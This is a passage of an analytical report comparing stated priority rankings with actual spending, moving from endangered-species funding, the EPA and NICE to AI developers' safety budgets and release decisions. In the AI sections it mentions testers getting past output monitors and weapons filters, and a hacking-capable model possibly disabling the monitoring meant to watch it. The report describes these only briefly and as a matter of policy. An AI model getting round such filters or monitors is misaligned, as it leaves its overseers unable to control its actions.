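| 1 to 3 | 415 | 33% | 44% | 1.32 |
| 4 to 9 | 732 | 59% | 51% | 0.87 |
| 10 to 18 | 101 | 8% | 6% | 0.74 |

So the average species in the top group got about a third more than an equal share. Spending follows the order of the ranking, but it declines only gradually from the highest ranks to the lowest. Two species, the bald eagle and the Canada lynx, account for most of the money in the bottom row. Without them, the lowest ranks would show much less spending, and spending would match the ranking more closely.

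GAO could trace only 52% of the recovery budget to particular species, because most of it pays the salaries of biologists who work on many species. It also assumed that the average cost of a recovery plan was the same in every priority group. The costs of individual plans ranged from $18,000 to more than $107 million, so a large amount spent on one species might cover a smaller share of its needs than a tiny amount spent on another.

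The auditors found consistency where Restani and Marzluff had found that rank explained almost nothing, partly because they used different tests. A group's average spending can rise with priority even when spending within each group varies greatly. In 2003 the Service spent $2.81 million on the California condor, ranked 4c, while 25 of the 415 species in the top group had received no traceable recovery money in four years.

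They also counted different spending. The Service's recovery spending in 2003 was about $48 million, or 4% of the $1.2 billion that federal and state bodies reported for endangered species. The Service's guidelines don't apply to most of the rest. GAO's lists of the 20 species with the highest spending in each category show the difference.

| | Top 20 by the Service's recovery spending | Top 20 by all reported spending |
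| --- | --- | --- |
| Species ranked 1 to 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Lift | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Species in conflict with development | 14 | 18 |

In a random selection of 20 species, at least 11 would come from the top group about 4% of the time, and at least eight about a third of the time. The ranking therefore seems to have had some influence on the spending it governed and little on other spending. Studies of total spending found weak results partly because they included agencies that never adopted the ranking. That doesn't explain Simon and colleagues' result, which was about the Service's own spending, although the Service may have improved between 1990 and 2003.

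### Why the money left the ranking

The Service's headquarters divides recovery money among its regions using a workload formula, not the ranking. The formula gives each species from 2 to 7 points. An animal gets 2 points and a plant gets 1. A species that migrates, lives in water or occupies more than a million acres gets another 5, while one that occupies less than a thousand acres gets another 1. A region with 40 migratory bird species would have 280 points, and a region with 100 plant species that each occupy less than a thousand acres would have 200, even if every plant ranked above every bird.

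Officials gave GAO sensible reasons for this. Regions need steady budgets to pay their staff, and ranks can change from one year to the next. A rank also contains no information about cost. Because ranking involves judgement, officials worried that regions would quarrel over the ratings if money depended on them. The officials expected the regions to apply the ranking later.

The ranking was not the main factor in any region. Regional offices mostly looked for partners who would share the cost. For ten years, the Southwest region had put most of its discretionary recovery money into the whooping crane, the Mexican wolf and two other species, all of which had long-standing partners. Its officials admitted that they didn't know the four species' ranks until the auditors arranged a meeting. All four were in the top group, but so were about 80 other species in the region's care, 20 of which had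 no recovery spending attributed to them.

The ranking had little to do with this match, but an auditor who checked only the four species would have recorded a match rate of 100%.

Field offices paid more attention. Of the ten that GAO contacted, four used the rank as a key factor and five considered the degree of threat without using the rank itself. Staff at the tenth said the regional office directed most of their spending.

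The departures include all the types described at the start of this report:

- **Legal mandates.** The Canada lynx, ranked 15, got money because recovery staff had to respond to litigation. Congress also directs some of the recovery budget to particular species every year.
- **An urgent case.** A road expansion in Utah threatened an endangered plant called the clay phacelia, so staff worked with partners to collect its seeds.
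- **An exception.** A species' rank falls as it recovers, so the bald eagle was down to 14c just when it needed money for the final steps towards leaving the list. Regions had been making room for such cases themselves. From 2004, headquarters had a special fund for species close to recovery or close to extinction.
- **An override.** A California office had 65 species ranked above the red-legged frog. But a landowner in Calaveras County, the setting of Mark Twain's story about a jumping frog, was eager to build a pond for it, and the office took the chance.

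GAO found that the projects Congress had chosen through earmarks were spread across the ranks in much the same way as other spending, although the Interior Department complained that including them made its record look worse than it was. GAO's finding is compatible with Borck's that an earmarked species got about twice as much money. Congress may have favoured some species at every rank, which would make spending more varied without shifting it towards lower-ranked species.

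Partnerships are harder to judge. In another project for the red-legged frog, a California office put in $20,000 and got a study worth $60,000. If a partner will triple the Service's money for a lower-ranked species and add nothing for a higher-ranked one, the lower-ranked species may well be the better use of the money. People who reject spending by risk rank would expect this. They can also point out that recovery potential predicts spending in nearly all of these studies, while threat often doesn't. However, a partnership can continue after the reason for it has gone, and the Service did not routinely check whether its old partnerships still made sense.

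The Service and its auditors disagreed about what the ranking was for. The Interior Department argued that the law directs it to favour the species most likely to benefit from a recovery plan, particularly those in conflict with development, and that nothing required it to fund the highest ranks first. GAO replied that the Service's guidelines give the most threatened species the highest priority. If the department was right, agencies that spent more on species in conflict with development were following the statute more closely than the ranking did, because the Service used conflict only to break ties.

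This evidence gives mixed support to the view that most departures are reasoned. Officials could give good reasons when the auditors asked. But the Service didn't routinely measure how far it had departed from its ranking or record why, so nobody could learn from the departures or tell good reasons from bad ones. GAO recommended that the Service measure the departures, record the reasons and publish the results, and the department agreed.

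### Newer spending data

Moore and colleagues studied a much longer record, from 1993 to 2016, and included plants and invertebrates. They found that the priority system mattered more than most earlier researchers had thought. One step up the three-point threat scale was associated with about 15% more spending, and high recovery potential with about 10% more. Distinctiveness had no clear effect. The three factors therefore ranked in the order the Service intended, though all the effects were small.

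Moore and colleagues found that species in conflict with development had about 30% more spent on them, far below the fourfold difference in Borck's data. An important difference in method is that Moore and colleagues allowed for each species' usual level of spending, which absorbs lasting differences such as popularity. When they applied a stricter test, comparing each species only with itself in other years, a species whose threat rating rose still got about 15% more, but the effect of conflict was no longer distinguishable from zero.

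The ranking still explains very little of the variation in spending. In the stricter test, the priority ratings and all the other factors that changed over time together explained 0.2% of the variation that remained after allowing for each species' average and each year's average. One reason is that 72% of species kept the same priority number throughout, so there were few changes to analyse. The model also excludes salmon and other species managed by the National Marine Fisheries Service, because data were lacking. Chinook salmon and steelhead alone received 32% of all spending in the period.

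Other traits had much larger effects. Plants got about a sixth as much funding as comparable amphibians, and a species' funding roughly doubled with each additional Service region it lived in. According to All About Birds' *Who Lives, and Who Dies*, about 5% of protected species received more than 80% of the spending between 1998 and 2012, while 80% of species shared just 5%. The average species in the first group therefore got more than 250 times as much as the average species in the second, a difference that an 18-place scale was unlikely to account for.

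### The EPA compares risk with effort

For *Unfinished Business* (1987), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of the agency's senior managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and harm to welfare, such as damage to property. They had patchy data and relied heavily on professional judgement.

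The staff found that their rankings didn't match the agency's work well. They rated indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, damage to the ozone layer and global warming as relatively high risks, but the agency put little effort into them. It put a great deal of effort into hazardous waste sites and leaking underground tanks, which the staff rated as medium or low risks. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its experts' estimates.

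Congress was responsible for much of the gap between the EPA's spending and its experts' rankings. The EPA had to carry out the laws Congress passed, and Congress had just expanded the Superfund programme for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. EPA managers had far less authority over indoor air. Even if the EPA had accepted all its experts' rankings, it would have had to spend heavily on waste.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a risk may have looked small because the agency had spent heavily on it. *Unfinished Business* suggests that an agency can work for years on priorities its own experts wouldn't have chosen. It isn't evidence that managers ignored a ranking they already had, because the ranking came after the spending.

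### A closer match: NICE

Dillon (1999) reported Weitzman's complaint that nobody could say what unit to use to measure the success of species programmes, when even health economists had agreed on a common unit. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses such a unit when it decides whether the National Health Service should pay for a medicine.

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state that people value half as highly counts as 0.5. NICE compares a new treatment with the care that patients already get:

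cost per QALY = extra cost / extra QALYs

A drug that costs £12,000 more than existing care and adds half a QALY costs £24,000 per QALY. For many years NICE's published range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE normally recommended treatments below that range and required an increasingly strong case for those above it.

Dakin and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, tested how well cost-effectiveness and other factors predicted NICE's decisions up to the end of 2011. They treated each decision as a yes or no for one treatment in one group of patients. Cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) alone predicted 82% of the decisions correctly, and few other factors improved the predictions much.

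Rejection rates at different costs are more informative than the models' overall accuracy, because always predicting approval would also have been right fairly often if NICE approved most treatments. In the model that predicted best, a treatment had a 25% chance of rejection at £27,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. Cost clearly affected the decisions, but NICE was applying a higher threshold than the one it published.

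NICE's written exceptions allowed some of the generosity. From 2009, it could give extra weight to treatments that extended life for patients with less than two years to live. In 2022 it replaced that rule with one for severe illness, which multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much health patients stand to lose. At a weight of 1.7, a drug that costs £48,000 per QALY counts as costing about £28,200. Treatments for some very rare diseases go through a separate programme, where the threshold starts at £100,000 per QALY.

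Anyone can work out these exceptions in advance, and including them in an analysis makes NICE's decisions easier to predict. Dakin and colleagues thought that factors that are hard to quantify might also explain the gap. Pressure from patients and manufacturers is another possible explanation, since the departures tended to favour approval.

In December 2025 the British government announced that the threshold would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026, as part of a medicines agreement with the United States. A drug at £33,000 per QALY would have needed special arguments under the old range but falls within the new one, so approving it would count as compliance even though neither the drug nor the evidence had changed.

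### Why a yes-or-no rule is easier to follow

Part of the difference between NICE and the Fish and Wildlife Service comes from measurement, because an accuracy of 82% and an R² of 4% aren't on the same scale. The accuracy figure is the share of NICE's yes-or-no decisions that were predicted correctly. The R² is the share of variation in species spending that was explained, across more than a thousand amounts that are harder to predict than a yes-or-no decision.

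But departures are also harder for NICE because it has to decide on each treatment it appraises and publish its reasons, and the manufacturer can appeal. When a top-ranked snail gets no money, the species is missing from that year's accounts and there is no decision to appeal against.

The people who apply NICE's rule also control the outcome, because the health service normally has to fund an approved treatment within about three months, and no regional office can later divide the money by workload. NICE also doesn't have to say which other care will lose out. That makes its rule easier to follow than a ranking of everything the health service does, because the patients and managers who bear the losses aren't present when NICE decides.

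NICE's rule already includes benefit and cost, which removes one of the best reasons for ignoring it. Manufacturers also know roughly where the threshold is and can cut their prices to get under it, so some of the agreement between the rule and NICE's decisions comes from companies adapting beforehand.

A NICE committee still has to use judgement when it chooses between rival estimates of how long a drug's benefits will last, and a small change in the estimate can move the drug across the threshold. NICE is at least judging another organisation's product, whereas an AI developer with a release rule judges its own.

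## Evidence from AI developers' safety research

AI developers don't publish what they spend on each risk, unlike American agencies, which have to report what they spend on each protected species. Most evidence about the developers' safety research therefore comes from public promises, leaks and company progress reports.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

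Ten months later, in May 2024, both leaders resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI reviewed its teams' computing budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. The sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team still published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back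 its more ambitious ideas.

The refusals are hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how often OpenAI refused other teams' requests. If OpenAI refused 80% of all flex requests because chips were scarce, a high refusal rate for one team wouldn't show that its work had low priority. Scarcity is a weaker excuse for the small quarterly budget, because OpenAI had promised a share of its chips in advance rather than whatever was left over.

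Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. On either account, announcing the team as a priority wasn't enough to get it the chips.

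These sources spoke anonymously, and people whose team has just closed may be bitter. But they took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never used this power and would change the agreements. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Leike made similar complaints under his own name. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote him as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In a friendlier farewell, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial advanced AI.

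Kahn reported that at least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. Resignations give a one-sided picture, since satisfied employees rarely say publicly that they are satisfied. Leike's remark about computing power is better evidence than the general criticism, because he ran the team and knew what it had asked for.

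Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described doing more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders had changed their priorities rather than ignored them. But the refusals came before that statement, when OpenAI's published priority was still the old one.

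According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

### 20% of what, and by when?

OpenAI disputes that it promised the computing power to that team. In 2024 it told a group of US senators that the commitment applied to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was keeping its promise.

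The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which it described as additional to its work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer. In its letter to the senators, OpenAI referred to "AI safety" in general. A project to stop ChatGPT giving harmful advice would count under the letter's wording but probably not under the announcement's.

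The words "secured to date" also limited the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, and other outlets mentioned only a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

Even the team didn't know how OpenAI would spread the 20% over four years. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and the number doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800.

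| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all computing over four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of the chips OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20 of the original 100 chips every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5 of the original 100 chips every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| A few chips at first, most in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |

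The first reading requires 15 times as much computing as the last two. A team with two chips in the first year would have a tenth of what the first two readings require, but all that the last one requires. On the last reading, nobody can show until July 2027, when the four years end, that OpenAI has broken its promise. By then the 14 chips would be less than 2% of the company's total.

The New Yorker's figure has the same problem. For example, if OpenAI's total doubled from 100 chips to 200 and the team then had 2% of them, it had four chips, or 4% of the original 100.

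Outsiders can't say for certain whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. There is clearer evidence about how much priority OpenAI gave the work. For ten months, the team that OpenAI called its main bet seems to have received much less computing power than it should have under most readings of the pledge. This would be consistent with the pledge if OpenAI could supply the chips in the last of the team's four years, but that is the least sensible reading, because chips that arrive so late can't help the team much.

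### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added OpenAI's denial the next day. The company said the team still existed, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

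In both accounts, senior staff take responsibility for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree mostly about whether this arrangement is still a team, so they differ less than the headlines suggest. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on AI that can improve itself.

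According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. That points to commercial pressure, but a reorganisation doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work. An analyst could check this by comparing how many people and chips OpenAI assigned to each risk before and after the change.

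The new structure could make it harder to set priorities. A specialist in biological risk can't easily tell whether a spare engineer would do more good in cybersecurity, and Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had a complete overview. Jain could make such comparisons, but only if the specialists gave her comparable estimates.

Critics also point to the number of safety teams OpenAI has closed. Adnkronos lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. This is a crude measure, because the teams were very different. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Mission Alignment had seven employees, who promoted the company's stated mission and moved to other teams when it closed. The loss of senior staff may matter more, because a team can struggle to get what it was promised after its main supporter leaves, as Superalignment did.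 ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) names three recent departures, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke.

### Anthropic's roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic has kept a much better record of its goals. It logs every change to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the earlier wording of goals the company has finished or changed. The table shows outcomes as of October 19, 2026, for the goals Anthropic set in February 2026 and for two projects that grew out of them in April.

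| Goal | Original target | Outcome | Reason for any change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal | Other internal processes would keep the work moving |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete April 2, with two projects | None |
| First phase of a prototype high-security research environment (set in April) | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then completed | Staff needed for wider security improvements |
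| Prototype to verify which model produced an output (set in April) | September 30, 2026 | Completed on time | None |
| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete July 8 | None |
| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 | Anthropic is reconsidering which alignment goals work best |
| Internal method for getting past weapons filters | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 | None |
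| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open | None |
| Central, monitored records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | Open | None |
| Wider security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added | Anthropic is building more data centres |

The clearest override of a risk ranking is Anthropic's decision on May 5 to delay the security project, ten days before the deadline. Anthropic expected the wider improvements to do more for safety, and after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. People who don't think spending should follow the size of each risk would approve of the delay, but Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of how much the project or the wider improvements would help.

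The project was more useful than Anthropic had feared. By October, staff had listed the controls such an environment would need and begun to implement them. They had also built test environments to measure how much strict security would slow people down, and the company planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Staff did little on physical security, again because Anthropic preferred to spend the effort elsewhere.

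For the goal it finished early, Anthropic built an automated system for finding ways past its filters and compared it with the outside participants in its bug bounty. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. This is a strong result, but the published comparison covers only biological weapons, and the original goal also included chemical weapons.

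The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, a public document that describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic reports that it completed most parts of the goal. It kept the published constitution up to date, tested its models against it, and used interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in those tests. It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but no longer does so routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

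Anthropic fell short on one part of the goal, which was to test its own safety arguments thoroughly, for example by checking whether its methods could catch models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this testing but admits that the work was less extensive than it had intended. The shortfall was unexpected because in February Anthropic had been more confident about the parts of the goal that, like this one, didn't involve interpretability.

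Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date without saying whether it had met it. Stopping a check that finds nothing may be a sensible use of staff time, but Anthropic also dropped the goal after failing to complete part of it. That is closer to weakening a goal because it couldn't carry it out, which the company had promised to try to avoid. The roadmap names alignment as one of four areas where the company must improve quickly and dramatically, yet it no longer has a dated alignment goal, only a plan to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on them.

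### Two ways to score the list

Seven of the ten goals are closed. Under a strict rule, a goal counts as met only if Anthropic's published record shows that it did everything in the original wording by the original date. Under a lenient rule, it counts if Anthropic recorded it as complete.

| Closed goal | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data retention report | Yes | Yes |
| Starting the security projects | No, recorded a day late | Yes |
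| High-security environment, first phase | No, four and a half months late | Yes |
| Output verification prototype | Yes | Yes |
| Proposals for policymakers | No, recorded a week late | Yes |
| Getting past weapons filters | No, results cover biological weapons only | Yes |
| Claude's constitution | No, retired | No |
| **Total** | **2 of 7 (29%)** | **6 of 7 (86%)** |

Neither figure is quite fair. The strict rule treats a delay of one day like a delay of several months, and Anthropic may have finished some goals before it updated the page. The lenient rule lets the company move any deadline and still get full marks. Without the two projects added in April, the result is one of five under the strict rule and four of five under the lenient one, so the gap doesn't depend on them.

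The goals that came due first were also the easiest. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it could write a report and choose some projects by April. The three open goals involve large changes across the company, so the completion rate may well fall. Anthropic may also meet them too late to serve their purpose. It thought its models might automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had already met its threshold for automated research. All three open goals had later deadlines.

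Anthropic also set these goals, chose the tests and did the grading. Outsiders can't read the data retention report or inspect the security prototypes. One of the two policy goals that Anthropic added in October would be hard to fail, because the company can meet it either by publishing a proposal on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or by explaining why it decided not to.

Anthropic didn't have to keep the old wording, and without it nobody could have applied the strict rule. It also disclosed the incomplete testing and the skipped work on physical security. Those admissions make its account more believable, but they don't replace an outside check.

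The roadmap has no ranking, so the best clue to Anthropic's priorities is its decision in May, when two security projects needed the same staff and Anthropic put the wider improvements first.

### What specialists would fund

Developers publish little about their internal priorities, so researchers sometimes compare developers' work with an outside ranking. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) produced the most detailed one in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew well, and 53 researchers took part.

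The experts rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One was that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to get scores for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two:

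promise = importance × tractability

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25 out of 25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, tests for deception and persuasion third, and monitoring AI agents fourth.

Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", its importance score would have been 4.33 and its promise score 18.4, and it would have dropped to sixth. Areas received about five ratings on average, and O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. They advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

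*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used an AI model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They weighted their main figures by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

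The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. This seems to fit the survey fairly well, since six of its top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities. But Strauss and colleagues used only eight categories of safety research, so "testing and evaluation", like the wide tier described earlier, includes both tests the experts ranked high and tests they ranked low. A company could publish only on the lowest-ranked tests and still appear to agree with the experts.

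The match looks worse for persuasion, which was part of the experts' third choice. Strauss and colleagues found only about six company papers on the behavioural topics they searched for, which included persuasion, flattery and addictive features. They searched titles and abstracts for particular words, so they would have missed a paper that described persuasion as "manipulation".

Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with uses and problems they considered high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They blame commercial incentives and a school of thought that gives priority to unlikely but catastrophic dangers. If the second explanation is right, developers were following their own priorities. A company whose safety framework is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control can publish little on copyright and still follow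 that framework, even if Strauss and colleagues think it should study copyright more.

These comparisons don't test whether developers follow their own rankings, because the companies never adopted the experts' list. They couldn't have used it for most of this work anyway, since the survey ended in the same month as the collection of papers. The experts were also asked about the value of *extra* money. An area that already has plenty of researchers might deserve little more money, so a company could have many papers on a low-ranked topic without having made a mistake.

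The survey's funding amounts don't suit a large developer either. The experts rated access control, which limits who can reach a model and its systems, at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. They were judging what $10 million could achieve. Anthropic can spend far more and directly controls its own systems, so it may be right to put security near the top of its list.

### Resources moved after incidents

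The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in reportedly had a computing overhead of about 20%. If this means that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, its share of OpenAI's total computing depends on how much computing that work uses.

| Share of existing computing that OpenAI monitors | Monitoring as a share of the new total |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% |
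| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 17% |

Even the lowest of these is about as much as the Superalignment team reportedly received. The overhead also grows as OpenAI runs more agents, whereas the 2023 pledge applied to a fixed amount of computing power that soon became a small part of the total. An attack on another company seems to have led OpenAI to put more computing power into safety in a few weeks than its public promise did in ten months. However, monitoring protects against the agents that OpenAI has now, while the Superalignment team was trying to make much more powerful systems safe.

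In its largest known transfer, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects. The case wasn't urgent, although OpenAI's trouble that summer may have made the decision easier to defend to employees and investors.

The roadmap would be a poor guide to transfers like these. None of the 12 entries in its change log up to October 19 cites an incident or a legal duty as the reason for a change, and none of its goals is a target for staff numbers or computing power. An auditor who scored only the roadmap could miss the biggest shift in Anthropic's safety work that year.

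The effect on overall safety effort also depends on what the urgent work replaced. Anthropic took at least some of the engineers for this work from projects to make models more capable, which suggests a real increase in safety effort. OpenAI hasn't disclosed where it found the computing power for monitoring. If it came from product development, the incident added to OpenAI's safety work, but if it came from longer-term safety research, the incident may have delayed a project that OpenAI ranked highly.

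## Evidence from AI developers' release decisions

Release decisions are easier to check than research budgets, because the public can see when a model comes out and can usually read the rule its developer published beforehand. In the cases below, developers and their critics mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what the rule meant or whether the test that triggers it was good enough.

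### GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from December 2023, required tests for catastrophic risks and allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that safety staff had squeezed these tests into about a week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

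OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium, so the release formally complied with the rule. The complaint was about how OpenAI measured the risk. If a hurried test misses a dangerous ability, the model goes into the wrong row of the two-by-two table and its release still counts as compliant. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that competition affected the schedule but doesn't prove it.

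Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model passed the weapons threshold for these safeguards, but unlike with earlier models, it couldn't rule this out. It kept a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the lower safeguard level. Sonnet 4 was still at that level in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) named it as the most capable model without the stronger safeguards.

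Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security part of the ASL-3 standard. It no longer required protection against theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic considered the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before it has to meet it.

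Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have breached its policy without the amendment. Anthropic loosened the policy's security requirements in the same month that it rated the model more strictly than the policy required.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, up from eight for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the safeguards for High capability as a precaution, because it couldn't rule that capability out. It didn't think the results proved High capability, since the simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones.

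To meet the framework's requirement of sufficient safeguards, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier cyber features to verify their identity. Testers still found six methods that reliably got past the monitor, and the UK government's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged the safeguards sufficient anyway. The company reasoned that such methods are hard to find and that it could still detect and ban the people who used them.

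The public dispute was about a different clause, which covers OpenAI's own use of its models. A model with strong hacking skills could in principle disable the systems that monitor it, so the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

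| | Framework of April 2025 | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When does OpenAI need safeguards against misalignment? | For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability | Whenever a model has High cyber capability, as the clause states | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Did this model have long-range autonomy? | The term means carrying out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction | OpenAI can't show that it didn't, and an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work | No, judging by indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts |
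| What if the wording is unclear? | The Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about which models the framework covers | OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | OpenAI explained its meaning in the system card and will clarify the framework later |

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The OpenAI framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the danger, directly beside the list of required safeguards. However, the list itself contains no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. (Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project.)

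The evidence on autonomy was mixed. An American government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

The two readings are closer than they look, because the framework accepts a model's lack of autonomy as an argument that it is safe to use. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by making that argument in a formal report to its Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's own reading didn't require. The report would have been hard to write, since OpenAI also acknowledged that its internal monitoring wasn't yet good enough to support one. The monitoring checked the model's activity only afterwards, so it couldn't have stopped any harm.

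The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI treated an unproven ability as real when it rated the model's hacking skills, which led to more safeguards for customers, but treated another as absent when it considered the model's autonomy, which avoided safeguards inside the company. California had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January, but the state's attorney general wouldn't say whether there was an investigation.

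### Google and xAI

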